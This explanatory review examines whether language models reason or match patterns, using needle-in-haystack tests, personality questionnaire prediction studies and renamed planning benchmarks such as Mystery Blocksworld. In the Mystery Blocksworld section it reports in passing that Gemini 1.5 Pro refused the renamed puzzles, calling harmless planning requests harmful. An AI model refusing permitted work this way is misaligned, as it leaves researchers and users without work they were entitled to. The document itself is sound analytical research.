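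The reranker may do more than detect associations, so its success doesn't prove that association is enough. Its task is easier than that of a model reading the whole haystack, because it judges each candidate line separately. Its perfect ranking fits with the high scores on short texts, since linking the needle to the question is easy once something has singled out the needle.

If accuracy falls when a question needs a second step, the cause could be the extra inference or a weaker association between the words, so adding the step does not settle whether the model reasons. "Saxony" requires one more inference than "Dresden", but it is probably also less closely associated with the opera house. Likewise, "Brandade" appears less often near "vegan" than "fish" does.

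### Facts that training cannot supply

A test of reasoning would need a link between question and answer that the model could not have learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues built something close to this with made-up facts. Their text includes one line about Himalaya Inc. launching a smart wearable called FitBand and another about the company being based in Mumbai. To name the smart wearable from a company based in Mumbai, the model has to combine the two lines. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% right at every text length up to a million characters.

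This test removes the learned association, but the question again shares words with the relevant text. "Smart wearable" and "Mumbai" connect the question to the two relevant lines, and the company's name appears in both lines. The surrounding facts were also easy to tell apart from the relevant ones. High scores here are good evidence that the models can combine two facts they find in a text, but they don't show whether the models could do so without shared words to guide the search.

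Banerjee and colleagues also added a second needle to some of the vegan and lactose items. It stated the fact that the model would otherwise have to remember, such as the ingredients of Brandade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the character's diet in 65% of cases and the line about the food in only 21%. The fact about the food is true and the model may already know it, so a correct answer that cites only one line could rest on knowledge from training.

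Banerjee and colleagues made the second needle false to test whether models would follow the text over what they learned in training. In one version, falafel contains minced lamb, so the vegan cannot eat it. Average accuracy was 76.2% with true second needles and 69.2% with false ones. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that did not get worse.

The 7-point difference is hard to interpret. The true second needles also mention a character's name, which the false ones do not, so the two versions differ in more than truth. A model could also ignore the lamb and still name the vegan character, because falafel is strongly associated with vegan food. The test would be more informative with a second character who is allergic to chickpeas and a text that replaces the chickpeas in falafel with lamb. Ordinary knowledge about falafel would then favour the allergic character, and only a model that used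 the stated ingredients would name the vegan.

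## Predicting questionnaire answers from twenty personality ratings

In the tests so far, the right answer followed from the text, sometimes with the help of a fact such as where the Semper Opera House is. Nobody can deduce a person's answers to a stress questionnaire from their answers to a personality test, but a good guess is possible because people with frequent mood swings tend to report more stress. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Liu and colleagues asked whether language models make such guesses by reasoning about the person or by matching statements with similar meanings, and concluded that the models reason.

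### Four criteria and an experiment

Liu and colleagues argue that a convincing test has to meet four criteria.

1. The inputs should have little semantic overlap with the questions, and the model should have to predict each person's answer to each question. Both requirements make it harder to succeed by matching meanings.
2. The analysis should cover the whole pattern of correlations among psychological traits, because a model might get a single pair of traits right by luck.
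3. The result should hold for different models.
4. The test should give some view of the process, since reasoning and pattern matching can produce the same scores. Researchers dispute whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer, so other evidence is needed too.

The data came from 816 people in China who filled in ten questionnaires online during the COVID-19 pandemic. One questionnaire had 20 statements about the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions) and openness. The other nine covered stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and people's sense of their future.

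For each person, the model received the 20 statements with that person's ratings, such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree", and an instruction to play the person described. It then rated the statements in the nine other questionnaires, such as "I keep my emotions to myself", from 1 to 7. It did not see anyone's answers to those questionnaires.

To score the model, Liu and colleagues calculated how strongly the traits correlate with one another in the human answers, did the same for the model's answers, and compared the two sets of correlations. If neurotic people in the sample are more anxious, for example, the people the model plays should be too, and to a similar degree. The researchers consider it misleading to score the model by correlating its predictions with people's real answers, because the Big Five are only loosely related to some of the other traits and even an ideal predictor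 would get a low score on those.

R² measures how closely the model's correlations follow a straight line when plotted against the human ones, and it equals 1 if they follow it exactly. The slope of that line measures how strong the model's correlations are relative to the human ones. A difference of 0.30 between two human correlations corresponds to a difference of 0.30 between the model's if the slope is 1, and about 0.43 if the slope is 1.42.

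### The right pattern, but too strong

Gemini 2.5 had an R² of 0.92 and a slope of 1.42. Its answers reproduced the human pattern closely but exaggerated it, which Liu and colleagues call structural amplification. The result was almost the same (R² 0.91, slope 1.41) when they left out the Big Five and used only the correlations among the other traits. They tested seven models, most with and without a chain of thought, and the slope was above 1 in all 12 versions.

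The semantic-similarity baseline, which used fixed similarity scores to turn the 20 ratings into predictions, had an R² of 0.52 and a slope of 0.99. Liu and colleagues take the difference between these results and those of the language models as strong evidence that the models do more than match meanings. They also trained conventional prediction programs on the human answers. The language models were nearly as accurate without that training.

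Shuffling the 20 ratings left Gemini's slope at 1.41, and asking for one answer at a time left it at 1.42, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the ratings or on the model seeing a whole questionnaire at once. But both checks kept the wording of every statement, so they can't show whether the model was matching meanings.

Models with larger slopes also predicted individuals better. Liu and colleagues infer from this that amplification is central to how the models make predictions. A simpler explanation is that slope and accuracy both rise when a model makes fuller use of the ratings, however it does so.

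### Where the exaggeration comes from

Human answers contain noise. People misread statements, lose concentration or happen to be in a bad mood. The reliability of a scale is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such noise. Low reliability weakens the correlation between two scales, A and B:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

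Suppose stress and anxiety have a true correlation of 0.50, and the scales that measure them have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The observed correlation would be 0.50 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.37. A model that reproduced the true correlation without noise would give 0.50. If every pair of scales had these reliabilities, the model's slope would be 1/√(0.8 × 0.7), or about 1.34, even though it did not exaggerate the true correlations.

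Liu and colleagues estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a person's answers to the statements in a scale agree with one another. The average was 0.75 for people and 0.87 for the models. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.75, noise-free answers would give a slope of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, which accounts for most of Gemini's 1.42. When Liu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for unreliability, all the models' slopes fell to around 1.0. Consistent with this, correlations between the Big Five traits were slightly stronger among the 309 people who had not rushed through the questionnaires than in the full sample, with a slope of 1.08.

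A program can answer without noise even if it forms no abstract picture of personality. Liu and colleagues describe the models as idealised participants who filter out noise and so arrive at such a picture. But they also tested a conventional program, a linear regression, which predicts each score as a weighted sum of the ratings. Its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as they added more random noise to its predictions. This supports noise filtering, as they say, but it also means that a weighted sum can amplify more than Gemini did.

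Noise is probably not the only cause, because any program that predicts several traits from the same few ratings will make those traits look too closely related. Suppose anxiety and stress each correlate at 0.6 with neuroticism and otherwise have nothing in common. Their correlation is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even if the scores contain no noise. A program that predicts both traits from neuroticism alone will give every neurotic person high scores on both, and its two predictions will correlate at 1, because it leaves out everything else that makes people differ, such as a recent divorce or an easy job. This explanation is inferred from the experiment's design, and it would also explain why adding noise to the regression's predictions reduced its slope.

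Amplification is therefore weak evidence about reasoning. The R² of 0.92 is more impressive, because a model has to get the relative strengths of many correlations right to achieve it.

### Reasoning traces and summaries

To meet their fourth criterion, Liu and colleagues took the models that wrote chains of thought and had other language models list which of the 20 ratings each prediction relied on. They then compared these lists with the weights in a regression trained on the human data. The correlation was only 0.62 for individual statements, but 0.98 when they added up the statements belonging to each Big Five trait. The tested models picked the right trait, such as neuroticism, but did not distinguish well between the statements that measure it.

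Liu and colleagues interpret this as reasoning from concepts, but it fits pattern matching about as well. A model that treats all statements about negative emotions as interchangeable is doing something close to swapping equivalent fragments, as Chang and colleagues describe. The chains of thought may also be unnecessary, because the versions that wrote none also had slopes above 1. In a different task, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, found that asking for a chain of thought hardly improved models' estimates of personality from interviews. They suggest that the models relied more on meaning stored in their internal representations than on explicit reasoning.

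Many of the chains briefly summarized the person, for example as sensitive, imaginative and prone to worry. Liu and colleagues extracted these summaries and gave them to the models either instead of the ratings or along with them. The table shows the slope, followed by the average correlation between individuals' predicted and real scores.

| Model | Ratings only | Summary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
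| Claude | 1.62 / 0.442 | 1.54 / 0.403 | 1.65 / 0.445 |
| Qwen | 1.56 / 0.432 | 1.51 / 0.399 | 1.61 / 0.435 |
| GLM | 1.52 / 0.418 | 1.44 / 0.395 | 1.54 / 0.421 |
| Gemini | 1.41 / 0.374 | 1.33 / 0.345 | 1.44 / 0.389 |
| DeepSeek | 1.38 / 0.376 | 1.36 / 0.361 | 1.44 / 0.402 |

The summaries alone worked nearly as well as the ratings, and using both worked slightly better than using the ratings alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that a summary captures how traits combine in a person, which the separate ratings do not show. For three of the five models, however, adding the summary to the ratings raised individual accuracy by 0.003.

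Another problem is that the models wrote the summaries while predicting the questionnaires. The example that Liu and colleagues print says that the person often overestimates the probability of negative events, which is close to an answer on the risk perception questionnaire. A model that receives such a summary can reuse its own earlier guess, and combining two guesses tends to be more accurate than making one. The test would be fairer if the models wrote the summaries before seeing any of the nine questionnaires.

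The correlations of 0.37 to 0.44 in the table mean that the predictions from ratings account for about 14% to 20% of the differences between people. That may be near the limit of what 20 ratings can offer, as Liu and colleagues argue. But the close match between the correlation matrices describes how traits go together in the sample, and a model can get that right while being wrong about many individuals.

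### A second study, with measurements inside the models

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) ran a similar experiment on 272 Taiwanese university students, who had completed seven questionnaires with 16 subscales. They used 14 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have had only pretraining, and half were the same models after instruction tuning. Each questionnaire served in turn as the input, and the model predicted the answers to the other six.

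The slope was 0.52 for the smallest tuned model and 1.53 for the largest. Small models thus understate the correlations between traits, so not all language models amplify them. Hsu and colleagues then corrected the human correlations for unreliability. The results for models with at least 7 billion parameters depend heavily on which scores they included.

| Human scores used | Pairs of scores | Corrected slope, range | Mean |
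|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with reliability of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

Hsu and colleagues emphasise the last row and conclude, contrary to Liu and colleagues, that amplification remains after correction. They distrust the first row because Cronbach's alpha is unstable for subscales with only two statements. One such subscale had an alpha of 0.30, and dividing by a figure that is too low makes the corrected human correlations too large.

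This is a good reason to ignore the first row, but it doesn't explain the jump from 0.94 to 1.30 further down. The four subscales dropped there have reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.80, so the correction changes their correlations only moderately. The jump may just reflect which ten pairs were left. The last row has a different weakness because it assigns one reliability to each whole questionnaire, even if the questionnaire measures separate things, such as positive and negative emotions. The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

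Hsu and colleagues also looked at activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. They described imaginary people who had given the highest or lowest possible ratings on one subscale and random ratings on everything else. The model then answered open questions as these people, such as how they spend a weekend. For each of the 16 subscales, they took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a direction. They measured the cosine between each pair of directions and compared the results with the human correlations.

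In the largest tuned model, Qwen 14B, the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.66. Traits that go together in people, such as loneliness and negative emotions, also had similar directions. The correlation barely changed when Hsu and colleagues controlled for similar wording in the statements. In the base version of the same model, the correlation was only 0.13, yet the slope of its answers was 1.28, so a model can amplify human correlations without this internal arrangement, or at least without enough of it for the method to detect.

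In another analysis, they trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from activations, to predict people's real answers from the model's activations just before it gave its own. The correlations between the probe's predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 in nine models, including some whose own answers had slopes near 0.5. But when Hsu and colleagues applied the method to artificial data with known correlations, it gave slopes of up to 1.56 where the correct value was 1. The probe is itself a form of linear regression, so this is another case where a regression can amplify correlations regardless of how a language model thinks.

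The probe needed information about the particular person, since its slope in one model fell from 1.70 to 0.25 when the researchers shuffled the activations across people. That information may be no more than the ratings in the prompt. Because the probe is trained on people's real answers, it could learn that neurotic people tend to be lonelier even if the model did not represent that link. A second probe trained directly on the ratings would help show whether the activations contain anything more.

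Hsu and colleagues also tried adding directions to the activations to see how the answers changed. In one run, the pattern of changes correlated with the human matrix at 0.28. In another, which used directions obtained by a different method, the correlation was 0.14, which could easily be due to chance. They describe these experiments as exploratory and say that none of their results show that the measured directions are responsible for the model's predictions. In the abstract of the conference version, they made a bolder claim, suggesting that models encode psychological constructs and that their answers differ mainly in how they read out this knowledge.

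### How much the wording gives away

The prompts give the full wording of the 20 personality statements alongside their ratings, as well as the full wording of the statements to be predicted, although Liu and colleagues call the inputs quantitative. A model can therefore use the similarity in meaning between "You have frequent mood swings" and a statement about feeling tense or upset. The design limits the information about each person without removing semantic overlap, so the first criterion depends almost entirely on the similarity baseline.

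Wording is a powerful cue in questionnaires because people also respond to it. *Predicting Survey Responses* gives the example that someone who strongly agrees that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Less obviously, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job". According to *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, earlier studies explained up to 86% of the variation in the correlations of leadership questionnaires from meaning alone. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* adds that meaning predicts how ratings relate to one another, but not how high a person's ratings will be. Liu and colleagues chose to measure these relationships.

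Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, tested how well the wording of questionnaire items predicts the correlations between people's answers. They began with an ordinary embedding model and found that it handled opposites badly. "I am the life of the party" had a cosine similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", which describes the opposite kind of person. Incidental words also skewed the model's similarity scores. "I often feel blue" was about as close to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to another statement about depression.

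Hommel and Arslan therefore trained the model further, first on contradictory sentences and then on about 74,000 pairs of questionnaire statements with their correlations in human data. To test it, they had several hundred people answer 246 statements from a wide range of questionnaires and kept the 387 who seemed to have answered carefully. The table shows how strongly the two versions' predictions correlated with the real correlations in these answers.

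| | Pairs of statements | Pairs of scales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding model | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| After further training | 0.59 | 0.84 |

For pairs of scales, a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to an R² of about 0.71, compared with 0.25 for the untrained version. The model had no information about individual participants. It used only the text of the statements and labels for those worded in the opposite direction to the rest of their scale.

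Liu and colleagues' baseline resembles the weaker version. It is a reranker that scores relevance and had no training on questionnaires. A statement about mood swings and one about staying calm are relevant to each other, but people tend to answer them in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues reversed the predictions for statements worded against the scale they belong to, but this may not help when two whole scales are opposites, as neuroticism and resilience are. Part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.92 could therefore come from a poor measure of meaning.

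Hsu and colleagues also checked whether wording explained the match between model and human correlations. When they removed the effect of similarity between statements, the match fell by less than 0.01 on average. But they too measured similarity with general-purpose embeddings, which predict human correlations poorly and so can't account for much of the match. They acknowledge that the models could still be using psychological associations learned in training.

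Hommel and Arslan used more varied questionnaires than Liu and colleagues, so 0.71 and 0.92 are not directly comparable. They also trained their model on human answers, so it reflects more than the meaning of words. Still, the model predicts through learned associations between sentences and correlations, which counts as pattern matching under the working definition. It also comes much closer to the language models than the published baseline does.

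A more decisive test would focus on the statements that sound related but have almost no correlation in human data, and on those that sound unrelated but are correlated. If a language model's answers followed the human data in these cases, similarity of wording could not explain the match.

### Knowing which traits go together

Even then, the model could have learned the correlations in training. Psychologists have published a great deal about how neuroticism relates to stress and anxiety, and novels and advice columns often describe anxious people who dread uncertainty. A model trained on this text could reproduce the correlations by applying rules of thumb to each set of ratings, whether those rules came from research or from accurate stereotypes.

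Language models have such knowledge. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to estimate the correlations directly, and both models beat most laypeople and most academic experts. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* finds the structure of personality even in how models use single words, recovering traits such as extraversion and neuroticism from the probabilities that a model assigns to adjectives describing people.

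The models may have seen the questionnaires themselves. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, 2026) examined 21 models and found strong signs of contamination for popular questionnaires, including a 44-statement Big Five test. The models had memorised statements and could adjust their answers to reach a given score. Hommel and Arslan raise the same concern about public collections of questionnaire statements. Neither study looked specifically at Liu and colleagues' ten questionnaires, but most of these are also well known and years old.

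The predictions probably do not depend on memorised statements, though. ITEdgeNews' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses study finds* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote new questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and one on astrology, and correctly predicted how answers to the questions would correlate before anyone had answered them. General associations between descriptions of people seem to be enough. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, the researchers cautioned that predicting average answers does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

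A model that has this knowledge may not use it well. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports that simulated participants, whose prompts included personal details such as age, reproduced how statements group into scales but not the correlations between pairs of statements or the variation among real people. The ratings in Liu and colleagues' experiment were evidently more useful to the models. Turning 20 ratings into several dozen plausible answers takes some skill at combining information, but a linear regression combines the ratings too, so this skill does not have to involve reasoning about a person.

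It is hard to say what reasoning would look like in this task. Reasoning should still work when the content changes, but no general rule leads from mood swings to a dislike of uncertainty. The link between them is empirical, and a psychologist guessing the answers would also rely on knowing it. If researchers replaced the statements with invented words, neither the psychologist nor the model would have any basis for predicting the answers, unless the prompt also stated how the invented traits are related.

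## Planning problems with every name replaced

Unlike the personality task, a planning problem lists everything needed to solve it: the objects, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. Researchers can therefore replace every name without removing any of this information, and check whether a model still finds a solution.

### One plan under two sets of names

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver rearranges blocks with one hand, which holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from another block. It can take a block, or stack another on it, only if that block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

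Suppose block B is on top of block C, and blocks A and C are on the table. The goal is a tower with A at the bottom, B in the middle and C on top. A four-step plan achieves it: unstack B from C, stack B on A, pick up C, stack C on B.

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with unrelated words in place of the usual names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) lists all the replacements. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". "Province" means that a block is clear, "planet" that it is on the table, "harmony" that the hand is empty and "pain" that the hand is holding a block. "Object b craves object c" means that block B is on top of block C.

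The example now starts with these facts: b craves c, planet a, planet c, province a, province b, harmony. The goal is that b craves a and c craves b. The table shows the old plan under the new names.

| Ordinary step | Renamed step | Facts it requires | Facts it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from C | Feast b from c | b craves c, province b, harmony | pain b, province c |
| Stack B on A | Overcome b from a | province a, pain b | b craves a, province b, harmony |
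| Pick up C | Attack c | province c, planet c, harmony | pain c |
| Stack C on B | Overcome c from b | province b, pain c | c craves b, province c, harmony |

Each step also makes some facts false. Attacking an object ends harmony, for example, just as a hand is no longer empty once it picks up a block. Every required fact is either true at the start or made true by an earlier step, so the plan works even if the solver doesn't identify the objects as blocks.

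A classical planner is a program that searches for plans by applying the stated rules, so it handles the original and renamed versions of a problem in the same way. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners didn't depend on a particular domain, a set of rules shared by many problems.

### Early failures on Mystery Blocksworld

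Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 with ordinary names, one when misleading words replaced the names, and none when random strings did. They concluded that the models' occasional successes came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change". *PlanBench* (2022), which introduced the set of tests, contains the same argument.

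Feedback helped GPT-4 much more when problems used familiar names. A checking program reported the errors in GPT-4's plans, up to 15 times per problem. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had failed at first, but only 5 of 50 disguised ones.

In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), researchers trained a language model to plan and then tested it on a disguised Blocksworld it had not seen in training. None of its plans worked. It tended to ignore the new rules and answer with ordinary Blocksworld actions, which is among the clearest cases of pattern matching in this literature.

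By September 2024 the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the 600 normal problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the key and suggesting that it translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. It still solved only 10%, compared with 35% under ordinary names. Not knowing what the names stood for was therefore only part of GPT-4's difficulty. (Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer, calling the requests harmful. Words like "attack" and "pain" may have triggered its safety filter.)

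The same study included OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a long chain of thought. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings, although the random-string version also used a new prompt format. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 94% of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, and 52% after renaming. Valmeekam and colleagues, who had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

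The 2023 conclusion was stronger than the evidence in one respect. The researchers found that 39 of 50 people solved an ordinary Blocksworld problem, but they reported no human results for the disguised version. People would probably also find it hard to keep track of terms like "craves" and "harmony", so some of the drop in performance may reflect the effort of reading and remembering strange names.

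### A test with 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave newer models much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the tasks in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and a classical planner produced plans of more than 1,000 steps for some tasks.

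Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A validation program executed each plan and accepted it only if every step was allowed and the final state met the goal. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 of the 360 tasks, while the competition winners DecStar and Scorpion Maidu solved 227 and 234.

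The researchers then replaced every action, relation and object name with a random string. This makes no difference to the classical planners. The table shows how many tasks the language models solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Net loss, as a share of tasks solved before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
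| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners. When random strings replaced the names, it still beat two of them and came within three tasks of the third. A model that only associated familiar action names with familiar plans could not have done this well on the renamed tasks.

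The table gives each model's loss as a share of its original score because the gap in percentage points is misleading on its own. GPT-4.1 dropped 5.6 points and GPT-5 dropped 14.7, but GPT-4.1's score fell to zero. A model that solves few tasks to begin with can't drop by many points.

Small differences may also be due to chance, since each model tried each task once. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks in one domain after renaming, and it is hard to see why random strings would have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer, a small enough drop that a second run might give a noticeably different figure.

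Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more tokens of reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536. It may have failed some of the 14 tasks because it ran out of tokens.

### Recognising a disguised domain

Renaming leaves the structure of a problem visible. Someone who knows Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, might recognise it from rules written entirely in random strings. A model could do the same and then draw on what it learned about Sokoban in training.

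Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought. On the renamed tasks it consistently identified four domains:

- Blocksworld
- Sokoban
- Floortile, in which robots paint a floor
- Transport, in which vehicles deliver packages

It never identified the other four:

- Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies
- Miconic, which is about running an elevator
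- Rovers, which is about exploring a planet
- Spanner, which is about collecting spanners to tighten nuts

The next table gives the number of tasks solved in each domain before and after renaming, with the net loss in brackets, so that the two groups can be compared.

| Model | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognise | Domains it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 141 to 134 (5%) | 104 to 97 (7%) |
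| GPT-5 | 132 to 109 (17%) | 73 to 43 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 107 to 81 (24%) | 50 to 12 (76%) |

The left-hand column is the best evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan without familiar names. It lost 7 of 141 tasks in domains it showed no sign of recognising. A chain of thought may leave out something the model uses, so this doesn't prove that earlier knowledge played no part.

Gemini also lost 7 tasks out of 104 in the four domains it recognised, gaining 4 in Transport and losing 11 of 74 in the other three. Recognition may still have helped, even though this loss was no smaller than in the domains it did not recognise. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more in these four domains than in the others, which suggests that the four are especially hard without meaningful names. Gemini might have lost more there too if it had not recognised them. Corrêa and colleagues could not check GPT-5 for recognition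 in the same way because its chain of thought is hidden.

A model that recognizes a task as Blocksworld can use a known method. Gemini, for example, often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. But to plan for a new arrangement of hundreds of blocks, the model still has to apply that method to the facts it is given, using names it has never seen before.

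Recognising a puzzle can greatly shorten a model's reasoning, though. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on four-block puzzles with 15 different sets of names. The model recognised Blocksworld in only one set, which used random strings, and translated the strings directly into the usual actions. It needed about 2,000 tokens with that set, instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld. If so, the random strings made the test easier because the model could recognise it from them.

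### Replacing the names a few at a time

The experiments so far replaced all the names at once, but Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced them gradually in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model without special training in reasoning, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and relation names with meaningless tokens.

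| Names replaced | Valid plans | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 27 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 25 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 19 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 15 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 16 |

The shortest solution to each task stayed the same throughout, so the problems did not become structurally harder. Qwen never refused to answer. As more names changed, it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

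The fall from 27 solved tasks to 16 is large enough to take seriously, but the steps in between are too small to interpret separately. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for the original names and 26% to 55% for the fully renamed version. Because both versions use the same tasks, counting those that changed from solved to unsolved would be more sensitive than comparing totals.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to the loss of meaningful vocabulary, but their limit of 2,048 output tokens may have contributed. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen 2.5 model wrote an average of 353 tokens for an ordinary puzzle and 1,479 for a disguised one. If the larger model also wrote more when the names were strange, the limit may have cut off some of its answers.

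### Names that suggest something else

A name with a misleading meaning can hurt the solver more than a meaningless name, which gives no help. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the four-block puzzles with ordinary names, but between 5% and 47% in each of the 15 disguised versions. It did worst when the new names described another coherent process, such as legal proceedings or a gardening cycle, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close". It did better with unrelated words. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that connected names make it harder to abandon the words' usual meanings.

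Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for names that would lower models' scores as much as possible. They used Blocksworld and two easy tasks in a small grid: Go To Object, where the solver walks to a particular object, and Unlock, where it fetches a key and opens a door. A program confirmed that each renamed task was still solvable. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two reasoning models from 2025 solved in a single attempt.

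| Model and task | Original names | Random English words | Names chosen to make models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Go To Object | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Unlock | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| o4-mini, Go To Object | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| o4-mini, Unlock | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92 | 44 | 40 |

Obadinma and Zhu report that the chosen names cut success by over 70%, but this is true of only three of the six rows. On Blocksworld, o4-mini did only slightly worse with these names than with random English words, so most of the drop there came from losing the familiar vocabulary.

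The researchers then asked the models to work out what each name stood for, rewrote the tasks using the models' translations, and had them plan again. On Go To Object, o4-mini's success rose from 60% to 98%. On Blocksworld, it rose from 40% to 64%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 33% to 55%. The models could thus recover many of the meanings when that was their only task, though less reliably in Blocksworld.

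A third model judged whether the translations matched the original meanings. It counted 82% of o4-mini's translations as matches on Go To Object, and about half of each model's on Blocksworld. But it had also counted roughly 30% of the misleading Blocksworld names as matches before any translation, so these figures are imprecise and the improvement in planning is more convincing.

Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models understand the renamed tasks but struggle to interpret the names and plan at the same time. GPT-4's trouble with the Mystery Blocksworld key fits this explanation. But translation also restores familiar words, along with any associations the models learned between those words and good plans. The experiment can't show whether the models improved because of these associations or because they no longer had to interpret the names while planning.

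Feedback helped the newer models more than it had helped GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 solved 33% of the Blocksworld tasks under the chosen names in one attempt, and 76% when it had up to three attempts and received a checker's comments on each failed plan. It could evidently correct many of its mistakes with this feedback.

### Renamed game rules

To plan, a model has to choose actions and keep track of what they change. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested the second skill on its own. They gave four models the rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, in a formal logical language. Each model received a sequence of five moves and had to write out the complete state of the game afterwards. An exact simulator supplied the correct answer.

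The researchers replaced the names with random strings, numbered placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", or ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest". The table shows the percentage of final states each model got exactly right.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
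| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Every model did worst when ordinary nouns replaced the original names. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the nouns' everyday meanings conflict with the rules, while random strings force a model to rely on the rules alone. Placeholders also carry no meaning, but they look alike and may be easy to mix up. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings than with placeholders, although two other models did about equally well with both.

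Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, but GPT-OSS lost about four fifths of its correct answers.

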